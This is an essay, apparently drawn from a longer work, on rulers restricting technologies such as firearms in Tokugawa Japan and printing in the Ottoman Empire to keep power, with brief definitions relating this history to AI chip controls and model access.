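# Rulers who restricted technology to keep power, and what their record says about access to AI

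## What it means to restrict a technology to keep power

Technology denial means deliberately keeping a technology, or the means to make it, from a group that would otherwise use it. Governments have done this with firearms, printing presses, factory machines, photocopiers, nuclear equipment, encryption and, since 2022, the chips that run artificial intelligence. Some of these limits protected people from a dangerous technology, others helped rulers keep power over their people, and many did both, which makes them hard to judge.

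Two more terms separate those effects. *Entrenchment* means making those who hold power harder to replace or hold to account. A *safety restriction* is a limit expected to prevent harm to people in general, whoever holds power. Both definitions depend on effects rather than motives, so a single rule can be a safety restriction and also cause entrenchment.

Suppose the council of a small walled city forbids anyone to store more than five pounds of gunpowder outside the council's own magazine. Private stores have blown up twice in ten years and killed neighbours. The rule is a safety restriction because it stops the explosions, and would do so under any other council that kept it. But the militia captains used to hold their own powder, and twice in living memory they marched on the council hall and replaced the council. Now they would have to capture the magazine first. The rule therefore also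 entrenches the council, and would do so even if every councillor had voted for it only to prevent explosions.

In its session of 1670 and 1671, the English Parliament passed a law to protect game that, on paper, also barred most of the population from having a firearm. *An Act for the better preservation of the Game*, available on British History Online, opens with a complaint about "disorderly persons" who had left their trades to take rabbits, hares, pheasants and partridges. It forbade anyone without land worth £100 a year, or a long lease worth £150, to keep a gun, a bow, a greyhound, a ferret or a snare, though the heirs of esquires and of men of higher rank were exempt. A gamekeeper with a justice's warrant could search a suspect's house by day and keep any gun he found for the lord of the manor. English legal commentators of the next century listed preventing popular insurrection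 among the reasons for game laws, and thought lawmakers had it in mind more often than they admitted. The Act is a poor example of a safety restriction because its declared benefit went to the owners of the game.

The Act did not change how England chose its Parliament or its king. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for voting or for repealing laws, from functional entrenchment, which works through ordinary policies that strengthen allies or weaken opponents. One of its examples is Wisconsin in 2011, where the Republican legislature cut back collective bargaining for public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. American courts police formal entrenchment but mostly leave functional entrenchment alone. A limit on guns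 or presses is functional entrenchment and, like the Wisconsin law, is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary regulation.

### Subjects and rivals

A ruler may want to keep a technology from their own subjects or from a rival state, and success means something different in each case.

Rulers who restrict a technology among their subjects worry that it will change who can organise, arm or inform themselves. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, distinguishes the power that political institutions assign by law from de facto power, which is the ability that resources give a group to organise, sway legislators or threaten violence. On that account, a group that acquires muskets or printing presses gains power even if no law changes. A restriction on subjects succeeds if the ruler stays in power and is more secure because of it.

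A state that denies technology to a rival wants a lead over it, and the denier's hold on its own government is rarely at stake. It usually does this through export controls, which Cremean (2026) describes in the American case as federal regulation of the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2025), the core purpose of American controls since 1949 has been to keep a qualitative military edge. Other governments, and some American administrations, have had further aims. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) lists aims ranging from permanent denial to a short delay that brings the other side to the bargaining table, and argues that each regime's effectiveness has to be measured against its own aim. An eight-year delay may therefore be a complete success against a rival state, but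 a ruler who keeps the printing press from his subjects for that long succeeds only if those years mattered to his survival.

Keeping a technology from subjects also takes different means than keeping it from rivals. A ruler's police can search a subject's house but not a rival's laboratory, and the rival has a treasury and spies of his own. The two aims can also conflict, because a ruler who keeps machinery from subjects for fear of what they might do with the wealth gives up the taxes and weapons the machinery would have brought.

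### From the register to the ban

The mildest tool is *registration*. People must put their names on a list before they use or sell a technology, but the authority turns nobody away. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) ranked controls on occupations, with registration as the mildest, and said it might be justified for gun shops because the police want to know after a crime who had access to firearms. A list restricts very little by itself, but it is the first thing an official would need to confiscate the technology later.

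*Licensing* goes further, because the authority can refuse permission and can fine or jail anyone who goes ahead without it. Friedman, who opposed licensing even for doctors, observed that its backers always justify it as protection for the public, while the pressure for it comes from the trade itself. The trade then tends to run the system. He cited a finding by the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn that three-quarters of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of people who already held the licence. The conditions for a licence can also be unrelated to competence. Under a Texas statute of 1952, applicants for a pharmacist's licence had to swear that they were not Communists, and Washington State demanded a similar oath from veterinarians. Friedman chose his examples to discredit licensing, and a few state laws are not enough to support his claim that the pressure "invariably"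 comes from insiders. Still, the Texas oath clearly shows officials using a power to refuse, which they held for the sake of public health, to screen for loyalty.

Under a *monopoly of supply*, the ruler, or a maker the ruler picks, is the only source of a technology. *The political reception of innovations* (Frieden and Silve, 2021) models an elite that can take over, tax, encourage or block an innovation, and concludes that the elite would take over every innovation if doing so cost nothing. In practice, some innovations are too hard to copy. Where a ruler can maintain one, a monopoly is more attractive than prohibition because the ruler can use the technology, collect the profits and cut off an unreliable customer.

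A *ban* forbids the technology to everyone in the target group. Few bans cover the whole population. The Game Act, for example, let the gentry keep their guns. Such exemptions can matter more to a ban's effect on power than its severity does.

The effectiveness of any of these tools depends on supply. A *chokepoint* is a stage of supply with so few makers or routes that one authority can control it. Goswami's example is the manufacture of advanced computer chips, which takes place in a few plants worldwide. He sorts denial regimes by how much control the denying side has over the supply chain and how much other supplier states cooperate. He rates nuclear technology high on both and the encryption controls of the 1990s low on both. He made these ratings by judgement, without measurements, but considering both factors is useful because a state that controls only part of a supply chain depends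 on whoever controls the rest.

*Leakage* is the spread of a restricted technology by smuggling, copying, emigration or independent invention. During the Cold War the United States and its partners ran a committee called CoCom to keep advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc. Two manufacturers, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, broke its rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machinery. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the sale led to quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track.

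Some technologies are harder to restrict than others. Frieden and Silve point out that people can keep using an innovation in secret if it is easy to hide, and can take it to another country if it is mobile. A railway can't be hidden or taken abroad. A foreign merchant built a demonstration line in Beijing in 1865, and the imperial government had it torn up. Eleven years later other foreign merchants opened a ten-mile line near Shanghai, and within a year a viceroy ordered it dismantled. In 1900 China still had only 292 miles of track.

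### Three conditions for success

The Chinese government could enforce a ban on railways for decades. It is much harder to tell whether the ban kept the government in power. A restriction on subjects preserves power if the ruler stays in power, the restriction contributes to that, and the ruler would be weaker without it.

The Qing dynasty lasted until 1912, so it met the first condition for a long time, but lasting that long proves little. Similarly, Levinson and Sachs do not count it as entrenchment when elected politicians stay in office simply because voters still like them.

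The second condition requires evidence of a mechanism at work, such as a plot that failed for lack of gunpowder or a pamphlet that no printer would print. Frieden and Silve attribute the Chinese ban on railways to the elite's economic interests, which cheap foreign goods arriving by rail would have damaged. If they are right, the ban protected incomes. It may also have protected the throne, but showing that would require separate evidence of a challenge that the lack of railways hindered.

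The third condition is that the restriction leaves the ruler stronger on balance. A restriction can meet the second condition and still fail this one. Without railways a rebel army moves slowly, but so do the emperor's troops, and the treasury loses the revenue from the trade that the lines would have carried. In the invented city, the powder rule disarms the militia captains, but if it also leaves the city unable to hold off a neighbour, the council has made itself weaker.

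It is hard to tell whether a restriction kept a ruler in power, because nobody can observe the same dynasty with and without railways. Historians can compare neighbouring states or look at what happened when enforcement lapsed, but rulers do not impose restrictions at random. Frightened rulers restrict more, so restrictions may be concentrated in regimes that were about to fall anyway, which makes a restriction that helped the ruler look harmful. Strong rulers enforce restrictions better, which makes the restrictions look more effective than they were. Acemoglu describes a loop in which institutions favour one group, and that group uses its power to maintain them and to take a larger share of resources. In such a loop, a ban is partly a result of the ruler's strength, so it is very difficult to say how much of that strength came from the ban. Rulers could also have used other methods. A government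 without a press law might have hired more informers and survived anyway.

Even with perfect records, people would still disagree about what to compare the ruler with. Levinson and Sachs find two baselines in common use among legal scholars. One is how easily a majority could make the same change through a more responsive process. The other is how hard it was to create the present arrangement, and by that measure an unpopular incumbent who had to beat an equally advantaged predecessor is not entrenched. Neither suits a sultan or a shogun, whom no majority chose. For unelected rulers the sensible baseline is the same ruler without the restriction, which has to be inferred. Rulers' letters and decrees, like economists' formal models of when blocking an innovation pays, are evidence of what a ruler feared but not of what the restriction achieved.

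Likewise, controls preserve a state's lead over a rival only if the lead lasts, the controls contribute to it, and it would have been smaller without them. Goswami thinks the last condition often fails in the long run, because a country that cannot buy a technology has a strong reason to build its own industry and may end up stronger for it. He expects this to happen with China in chips and AI. That is a forecast, and even if it proves right, the delay might still have been worthwhile for the state that imposed it.

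### Famous cases and silent ones

Nearly all the evidence on these questions is historical, and the famous cases are famous because they make good stories. Probably the two best known are that Japan gave up the gun and that Ottoman sultans banned the printing press, though specialists dispute or reject both. Writers keep repeating them to make a point, about peace in Japan's case and decline in the Ottomans', but they don't retell bans on things that turned out not to matter. Frieden and Silve note that many accounts of stagnating societies give resistance to new ideas and techniques as a major cause. Anyone who starts from a decline and looks back for a blocked invention will probably find one, and has no reason to check countries that blocked something similar and did well.

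Archives are biased toward failed restrictions, which leave more records than restrictions nobody challenged. Smugglers stand trial, officials write angry reports about seized goods, and merchants petition for repeal. A farm labourer who never bought a gun because of the Game Act left no record of that. A count of documented cases will therefore tend to overstate how often people get around restrictions. There is no simple correction, because records would be missing both if the rule worked perfectly and if nobody wanted the technology.

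It is unclear how far this history applies to AI. Acemoglu compares present decisions about AI to the spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century, arguing that small existing differences can have amplified effects in periods of disruption. This is a claim about societies, so it could hold even though a computer file is very different from a steam engine. The precedents for controlling technology are weaker. Goswami observes that the Cold War had two blocs, whereas technology can now travel through many channels and spread within a few years.

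The things being controlled are also new. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Unlike muskets or looms, weights can be copied perfectly, and nobody can recall the copies. *Gated release* means offering a model, or its riskiest functions, only to approved users. It resembles licensing, except that a company, rather than a government, often decides who gets access.

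## Firearms in Japan, 1588 to 1868

Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for two centuries, until American warships arrived. Kirkus Reviews (1979) described this as the only time in history that anyone had managed to turn back the clock, and noted that in Perrin's account nobody officially outlawed guns.

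An essay in the online library of the Nippon Foundation lists Perrin's three reasons for Japan's turn away from guns: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, foreigners already thought the country too strong to invade, and the Japanese despised a Western culture they associated with guns, Christianity and trade. Perrin, a Korean War veteran, hoped the example would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. The essay praises him for drawing attention to the subject, but calls it doubtful that any country would decide how to arm itself on ethical or aesthetic grounds alone.

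Enomoto (2018) points out in *Giving Up the Gun?* that both sides of the American gun debate have used the story. Gun-control advocates cite Japan as a success, while the gun-rights advocate David Kopel argues that it took a dictatorship to disarm the Japanese. Historians in Japan have rejected Perrin's claim since the 1980s. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun law to the Allied occupation, which ordered the government to collect civilians' weapons in 1945, rather than to an older tradition.

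### Hideyoshi's sword hunt

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who united Japan after more than a century of civil war, issued his Sword Hunting Ordinance in 1588. Its first article ordered peasants to give up their swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms and any other weapons. The second article, Enomoto notes, mentioned only swords and short swords, and officials mostly collected those.

*Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), a survey of firearms in the period, gives two lists of confiscated arms. The list from Kaga province has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. The list from Senboku in 1590 has 250 swords, 2,730 short swords, 78 bows, 35 quivers and 26 guns, so guns made up less than one per cent of the total there.

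Villages may have had few guns to take, or officials may not have known how many there were. Galindo García prefers the second explanation, because the government was still confiscating and regulating village guns around Edo, now Tokyo, in the 1650s. The historians Enomoto relies on think Hideyoshi's government made no serious effort to find guns. Some of its orders let peasants keep them to shoot boar, deer and other pests. Even in three districts near his castle where firing guns was banned, peasants could still own them.

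On this view, the sword hunt was mainly about who could wear two swords in public. Hideyoshi wanted a separate warrior class to do the fighting, and villages to bring their quarrels to his courts instead of settling them by force. That strengthened his rule without denying anyone firearms.

### Watching the gunmakers

Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of Japan at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, and his family ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1868. They governed through regional lords, the daimyo, who had their own domains and soldiers. Several of the strongest had fought against Ieyasu, and any attempt to overthrow the dynasty would probably come from them. Guns were made in a small number of towns, so the easiest way to restrict the lords' weapons was to control the workshops.

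According to Galindo García's account, the shogunate made Nagahama, in central Japan, the only authorised place for making guns and gunpowder in 1607. The gunsmiths in the village of Kunitomo there could not travel to other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report to Edo before selling a gun. Orders fell, and many smiths turned to making swords or tools or left for other towns. Ieyasu then appointed a commissioner of guns to keep the smiths from leaving, and paid them a stipend whether or not they made anything, so they would not need other customers. Around 1625, four master families and forty ordinary ones lived under this arrangement. By 1632, similar officials were supervising gunpowder and ammunition.

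Some of the documents behind this account are doubtful. Murase's student thesis on the Kunitomo gunsmiths, *鉄砲の伝来と国友を中心とした伝播*, discusses an order dated 1608 that sets much the same rules, barring smiths from working in other provinces and granting them a stipend in return. The text survives only in a file that two gunsmiths from the master families submitted in 1812, with a note that the original was missing. Murase thinks the master families produced it to justify their authority over the other smiths. Even if the order is genuine, its immediate purpose was to bring the smiths home to finish guns that Ieyasu had ordered. He had a use for the guns because he had yet to fight his last campaign, against Hideyoshi's heir at Osaka.

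The stipend doesn't seem to have worked for long either. According to Murase, the shogunate granted the village 174 koku of rice (one koku fed roughly one person for a year). The village's leaders took 90 of it, which left very little for the ordinary smiths. The village then offered to give up the stipend in exchange for work, and the shogunate agreed to take 580 koku's worth of guns a year.

The shogunate also stopped lords who could not buy guns at home from buying them abroad. It limited the building of ocean-going ships in 1605. By 1639 it had banned the trade between Macao and Nagasaki and expelled the Portuguese, and it moved the Dutch to Dejima, in Nagasaki harbour, where it could supervise them. These measures had other motives too, but they meant that foreign weapons could reach Japan only through ports the shogunate watched. A Dutch captain presented the shogun with a flintlock,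 a newer type of musket, in 1721, but the design never spread.

### What the workshops produced

The production figures for Nagahama are confusing. Galindo García reports that it made 53 large and 334 small muskets between 1625 and 1673, then 34 large and 250 small ones between 1706 and 1714, and presents this as a fall. But those totals average about eight guns a year in the first period and more than thirty in the second. The blogger lupusyonderboy gives nearly the same numbers as standing orders in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, which draws on Perrin and an article by Alexander Astroth. In that account, the orders were for 53 large guns one year and 334 small ones the next, then fell to 35 and 250 for most of the eighteenth century.

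That version is more plausible because it shows a real decline, from an average of nearly 200 guns a year to about 140. It also fits Murase's finding that the value of the shogunate's yearly order from Kunitomo fell from 501 ryō (gold coins) in 1672 to 300 and then 200.

Sakai, a port near Osaka, made far more guns than Nagahama, which is hard to reconcile with a monopoly there. Galindo García gives Sakai's output as 3,883 guns in 1653 and 2,483 in 1657. For the years around 1700, however, the article gives two figures, about 500 and fewer than 50, and credits both to the same book.

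The higher figure is right, or nearly so. In *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, a study of Sakai's blade smiths and gunsmiths, Yabuta (2023) uses a town record of yearly gun orders from 1652 to 1694. Orders fell over that period to a little under 500 a year. The record counts orders rather than finished guns, but Sakai had between 70 and 100 gunsmiths at the time, so the average smith could expect no more than about seven orders a year. Yabuta describes the trade as deeply depressed.

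The shogunate kept track of those orders. Under a 1696 agreement, Sakai's gunsmiths had to tell the local magistrate at once about any order for a gun firing a ball of ten monme (about 38 grams) or more, and report orders for smaller guns monthly. They also sent the Osaka magistrates a yearly ledger of orders, shop sales and repairs.

In 1743 the shogunate's warden at Osaka castle heard that the lord of Himeji had ordered 800 new guns. Officials summoned and questioned the two gunsmiths, and found that the lord had sent 250 old guns for repair. After that, the smiths had to submit a written statement for any order of fifty guns or more.

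The lord of Sendai, a wealthy northern domain, evaded this system by secretly sending craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then setting up a hidden gun works on his own land. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a heritage text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the works made weapons until the nineteenth century. A rule against sharing methods is difficult to enforce when a few dozen poorly paid people know them.

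The rules also created insiders with privileges to protect. In the 1810s the Hikone domain ordered a very large gun directly from Kunitomo Ikkansai, the most inventive smith in the village. The village elders objected that this broke the laws of Ieyasu and took the case to Edo. Murase writes that they lost, and that the court blamed them for letting the village decline while they relied on their privileges. Friedman made a similar complaint about American licensing boards, where people already in the trade controlled licensing.

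### Guns in the villages

None of this got rid of the guns Japan already had. Galindo García cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 in circulation during the Tokugawa period, most of them left over from the civil wars and many in the hands of commoners.

The strongest evidence against Perrin comes from local counts. Enomoto reports that in Matsumoto in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had 200. In the main districts of the Kumamoto domain, peasants had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

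Galindo García gives a more detailed account of what looks like the same Matsumoto survey, including confiscations that Enomoto does not mention. Inspectors found 1,040 guns in the villages. They recorded 439 for frightening animals away from crops, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, and confiscated the other 500. In the Kishū domain they recorded 6,994 guns and confiscated another 8,013. These surveys show that peasants were heavily armed and that the authorities were willing to take about half of the guns they found.

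They also suggest that the national estimate is too low. That estimate is based on the size of the warrior class, not on a count, and Kishū alone would account for 7 to 10 per cent of it.

In the Shimabara uprising of 1637 and 1638, about 14,000 peasants in the south-west rose against their lords. An army of around 120,000 struggled to defeat them, perhaps partly because the rebels hunted regularly and could shoot. The revolt gave rulers a strong reason to disarm their peasants, and the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords from the survivors in his territory. The shogunate then removed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and his successor returned the weapons in 1639.

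The shogunate tightened gun regulation later in the century, mostly out of fear of bandits and masterless samurai. In 1657 it limited the use of guns around Edo to hunting in the mountains and protecting crops. Four years later it told lords and magistrates in the region to license hunters and confiscate all other guns, and in 1675 it had to repeat the instruction. The shogun Tsunayoshi extended the rules to the rest of the country in the 1680s. Farmers who only needed to scare off boar were supposed to fire blanks.

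Villages did most of the daily work of controlling farmers' guns. A farmer's gun officially belonged to his lord, who lent it for a season or a year under a licence written on a wooden tag. The village kept track of the licences and asked permission for repairs. Enomoto describes one man who wanted to keep his gun for another year. His neighbours thought him selfish and gave it to someone they trusted.

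This form of registration was fairly effective but slow. People who could not get a licensed replacement bought guns illegally, and the shogunate issued several edicts against these "hidden guns" between 1805 and 1839. In the end it mostly offered their owners registration without punishment.

### Policy or peace

Astroth argues that Japanese gunmaking and innovation ceased "because it was deliberately put an end to by the Tokugawa bakufu" (the shogunate). In the passages that lupusyonderboy quotes, Astroth says that lords could no longer get guns at home or from abroad, so the shogunate had no need to make any. The same post quotes two historians, Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, who think guns lost their importance because the wars had ended. Enomoto, David Howell and the Japanese specialists deny that guns disappeared. They think the rules were meant to keep the classes apart by treating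 guns as weapons when warriors held them and as farm tools when peasants did.

Astroth and Enomoto disagree partly because they discuss different guns. Astroth is concerned with new weapons for the lords' armies, while Enomoto's evidence is mostly about peasants with old ones. The shogunate could have held back new weapons for the armies while tolerating old ones among peasants.

But lords could get guns, and Astroth goes too far in saying they could not. Sakai's surviving records largely list lords' orders. By 1842, nineteen workshops there had 239 lords among their regular customers, a number that includes some of the shogun's direct retainers. The shogunate also required lords to keep guns for its own wars, and the small domain of Mibu had to have 80 ready.

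There is little evidence for Perrin's belief that samurai thought guns were beneath them. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a ritual salvo.

The timing of the decline gives Astroth some support. Sakai was still making thousands of guns a year in the 1650s. If peace alone had ended demand, orders should have collapsed soon after the fall of Osaka in 1615, or at the latest after Shimabara. The historian Tsukamoto Manabu, whom Galindo García follows, places the two steepest drops around 1673 and 1704, after the shogunate had tightened licensing, first around Edo and then nationally.

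But the first of those drops came some fifteen years after the edicts that supposedly caused it. Another explanation is that muskets last a long time, so by the 1670s everyone with permission to own one may already have had one. Yabuta has figures for sixteen of the years between 1708 and 1742. New guns appear in only four of those years, in batches of 40 or 50, while lords sent hundreds of old guns for repair, including 349 from the lord of Takatori alone.

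Gun production later recovered under the same dynasty. In 1746 the shogunate allowed Sakai to make guns for farmers and hunters. The Inoue Sekiemon family's workshop went from making about 30 new guns a year in the 1750s to more than 200 in the early 1840s, and orders for Sakai as a whole passed 1,500 between 1861 and 1863. Yabuta links the revival to government encouragement of military training and alarm about Russian ships. Official permission and fear of a foreign threat both mattered, and their effects probably can't be separated.

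The case for deliberate suppression is stronger for new kinds of gun. In 1818 Kunitomo Ikkansai saw a broken Dutch air gun in Edo, repaired it, and built an improved version. One of his customers, a lord, urged secrecy because the shogunate might forbid the gun if it became widely known. The shogunate did forbid it in 1820, after Ikkansai had made about fourteen. The matchlock remained the only type of handheld firearm in use until 1854, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*.

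### What kept the Tokugawa in power

The Tokugawa shogunate lasted more than 250 years, with no serious civil war between the Shimabara Rebellion and the 1860s, though gun control was only part of the reason.

Peasants had guns but chose not to shoot at their rulers. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. Enomoto describes an unwritten bargain in which neither lords nor peasants would use firearms against the other. A lord who broke it risked losing his legitimacy and being punished by the shogunate, and most protesters wanted lower taxes, not a new government. Fear also restrained the peasants. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used bows, spears or guns in a dispute over land or water, and some villages with hundreds of weapons held back for that reason. The limits on use seem to have mattered much more than the limits on ownership.

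The shogunate had better ways to control the lords than restricting guns. It required them to travel to Edo regularly and live there for long periods with an expensive retinue, while their wives and heirs stayed in the city as hostages. It also positioned loyal lords where they could check those it doubted. A lord who rebelled would have immediately endangered his family, however many muskets he owned. Guards at checkpoints on the roads to Edo searched for firearms being brought toward the city and for women leaving it, who might be escaping hostages.

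Neither Galindo García nor Enomoto describes a lord who abandoned a planned revolt for lack of guns, which would be evidence that the supply controls worked, though such a plan might have left no trace. The controls probably helped most by giving officials information. A lord preparing for war would have needed to buy or repair guns in large numbers, and the inquiry of 1743, when officials heard about an order that did not exist, suggests that they would have heard about a real one. Sendai's secret workshop shows that officials could miss some gunmaking, but a single domain with its own gunsmiths was still far from war.

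All of this depended on the absence of foreign war. After Hideyoshi's failed invasions of Korea in the 1590s, Japan did not fight another major foreign war until the nineteenth century. European kings of the same period had to keep improving their armies, or their neighbours would have overtaken them. The shogun could safely leave his soldiers with the same old matchlocks as everyone else's in Japan, as long as nobody arrived with better weapons.

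### Rifles from abroad

American warships came in 1853, and within a few years the shogunate had to arm against foreigners while still watching its own lords. It could not afford to rearm the country by itself, so it let the domains rearm too, knowing that some might become too strong to control.

According to Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, the shogunate planned in 1855 to make 10,000 small arms at its Yushima armoury, and by 1861 it had about 8,000. They were smoothbore copies of an 1845 Dutch design, and rifles were about to make them obsolete. In a test that Hoya cites, twenty men fired ten shots each at a target twenty feet wide. At 300 yards, 16 per cent of the shots from smoothbore muskets hit the target, compared with 55 per cent from Minié rifles. At 400 yards, the figures were 4.5 and 52.5 per cent.

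In 1865 the domain of Satsuma, in the far south-west, held a shooting contest in front of its lord. A matchlock expert and his best pupils shot at a metal plate 200 yards away and mostly missed, and the few balls that hit left only faint white marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle, which loads from the rear instead of the muzzle, drove his bullets halfway through the metal. By then gunsmiths in Sakai were making more traditional guns than they had for well over a century, so the shortage was specifically of modern guns.

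The shogunate went to war with the domain of Chōshū in 1866. An observer from another domain was astonished by the Chōshū riflemen, who spread out, took cover and fired new breech-loaders. He saw no spears. Meanwhile, the domain of Satsuma was buying guns from foreign merchants at Nagasaki, the port where the shogunate had once confined the Dutch to keep control of trade. Hoya's list of Satsuma's purchases in 1867 and 1868 totals nearly 6,600 guns, many of them British Enfield rifles at 9 to 25 ryō each.

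Under the old controls, the shogunate was no worse armed than its enemies in the early 1850s, when Satsuma's men also had matchlocks. The shogunate then lost its power to decide who could catch up, because any lord with enough gold could now buy better weapons than its own workshops made. Between 1862 and 1867 it tried to rebuild its army around riflemen, with conscripts making up half the force, but this threatened the position of the warriors it had always relied on. In February 1868 the new government led by Satsuma and Chōshū told the domains joining its campaign against the remaining Tokugawa forces to send their riflemen and artillery and leave almost everyone else at home.

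## Printing in the Ottoman Empire and in England, 1485 to 1729

Printers across western Europe took up movable type within thirty years of Gutenberg's first books in the 1450s. The Ottoman Empire ruled the Balkans and Anatolia from Istanbul, and later most of the Arab lands, but no Muslim there printed a book in Turkish until 1729. The usual explanation is that the sultans banned printing in Arabic letters, the script of both Arabic and Ottoman Turkish. Bayezid II is said to have issued the decree in 1485, and his son Selim I to have renewed it in 1515 with death as the penalty.

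The historian Kathryn Schwartz looked for Ottoman decrees banning print and could not find them. In an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) reproduces, she concludes that the surviving sources do not support a ban. Such a ban would have been an unusually clear case of rulers denying a technology to their subjects for generations. England restricted its presses in the same centuries, and its charters, decrees and statutes survive.

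### The decrees that survive

*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) treats the ban as a rumour and traces it from early modern Europe to twentieth-century historians. Blair (2023), a historian of the book who taught Schwartz, reports that various authors mention four bans, but Schwartz could confirm only two sultans' decrees about printing, and neither was a ban.

Murad III issued the first decree in October 1588, after two European merchants complained that people were breaking open their shipments of printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish and taking the books for little or no money. He ordered his officials to let the merchants trade safely and to make buyers pay the proper price. The Medici press in Rome printed the decree at the back of its 1594 Arabic edition of Euclid, presumably to reassure customers. Pearse's *Printing banned by Islam?* reproduces both decrees in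 English.

Ahmed III issued the second decree in the summer of 1727. It allowed two officials, İbrahim Müteferrika and Said Efendi, to print dictionaries and books on history, medicine, astronomy, geography and logic. It excluded books on Islamic law, commentary on the Qur'an, the traditions of the Prophet and theology, and it appointed four learned men to oversee the proofreading. The decree mentions no earlier prohibition. It says that wars had destroyed many books and copyists had grown careless, and it recommends printing as a way to produce thousands of accurate copies with little effort.

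### How the story spread

Schwartz traced the bans to André Thevet, a French friar and royal cosmographer, who mentioned them in 1584 in a chapter on Gutenberg. Thevet wrote that in 1483 Bayezid had forbidden the Turks to use printed books, on pain of death, and that Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. He gave no source, and he was writing a century after the first decree he described. According to Blair, he knew no Arabic, and another man sued him for publishing an account of Brazil without crediting its real author. Later writers changed the date to 1485 and turned a ban on using printed books into a ban on making them.

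By the late seventeenth century, the story that the Ottomans had banned printing was common enough that Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli contradicted it. Marsigli was an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war and spoke their language. He wrote that nobody had forbidden the Turks to print, and that they refrained in order to protect the livelihoods of their copyists, of whom he counted 90,000 in Istanbul.

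His correction had little effect. In the late eighteenth century an official of the French royal library repeated the story of the 1515 order, citing manuscript notes that nobody has since identified. Schwartz suspects that they derived from Thevet. In 1848 *Chambers's Edinburgh Journal* told its readers that Muslims had obeyed the ban with "equal ignorance and fanaticism" until the eighteenth century. The Ottoman reformer and historian Ahmed Cevdet Pasha argued that a religious faction had held printing back, and concluded that a modern state must limit the influence of religion. In the twentieth century the historian Bernard Lewis repeated the story of the ban in a standard textbook, which lent it authority.

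The economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) open their discussion of Ottoman policy in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* with the decree of 1485, but admit that its authenticity is not well established. They report that a Turkish scholar, Efdaleddin, objected to the story in 1916. Efdaleddin pointed out that the Ottoman archives held no decrees from before 1553, so an earlier writer who had referred to the decree as if it existed could not have seen it.

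As Pearse notes, if so few decrees survive from the period, the absence of this one is weak evidence that it never existed. But the only early witness is unreliable and late, which is a poor reason to believe in a death penalty. Events in Istanbul in the following years make a general ban on printing even harder to believe.

### Presses and imported books

Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, and many settled in the Ottoman Empire. Two of them, the brothers David and Samuel ben Nahmias, finished printing a Hebrew law code, *Arba'ah Turim*, in Istanbul on 13 December 1493. According to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, they printed it on paper from northern Italy with the type they had used for earlier books in Spain and Naples. Jewish printers produced about 800 titles in the city before the nineteenth century. An Armenian press opened in 1567 and a Greek one in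 1627.

Many writers, including Coşgel and colleagues, say that the sultans let non-Muslims run presses on condition that they avoid Arabic letters. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, the fullest recent study, finds no such permit in the archives or in the books themselves, and thinks non-Muslims probably printed without asking. The evidence for some restriction on Arabic type is better. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the late 1540s, reported that Jewish printers could not use it, and two other travellers said the same. In 1634 the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman, who wanted to print a book in Hebrew, Latin and Arabic, wrote in a letter that he would have to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want Arabic type. His letter is probably the best evidence of the four, because travellers copied from one another, while Roman was describing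 a practical obstacle to his own plan.

Whatever the rule was, it did not cover the whole empire or last until 1727. Athanasios Dabbās, a Christian bishop, printed with Arabic type in Aleppo from 1706 to 1711. Block-printed tax receipts in Arabic script also exist from the 1690s, though either officials or forgers may have made them.

When Ottoman authorities did close a press, they were usually reacting to its books. Soldiers destroyed the Greek press in January 1628, after Jesuits who objected to its Protestant leanings persuaded the court that it was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials shut an Armenian press for printing Catholic works but left the other Armenian presses alone, on the grounds that Armenians had long printed books. Language Hat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?* quotes the historian of invention Anton Howes, who concludes that nearly all the evidence of suppression concerns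 non-Muslims. He speculates that officials first worried about unbelievers printing Islamic texts and later about foreign missionaries and merchants.

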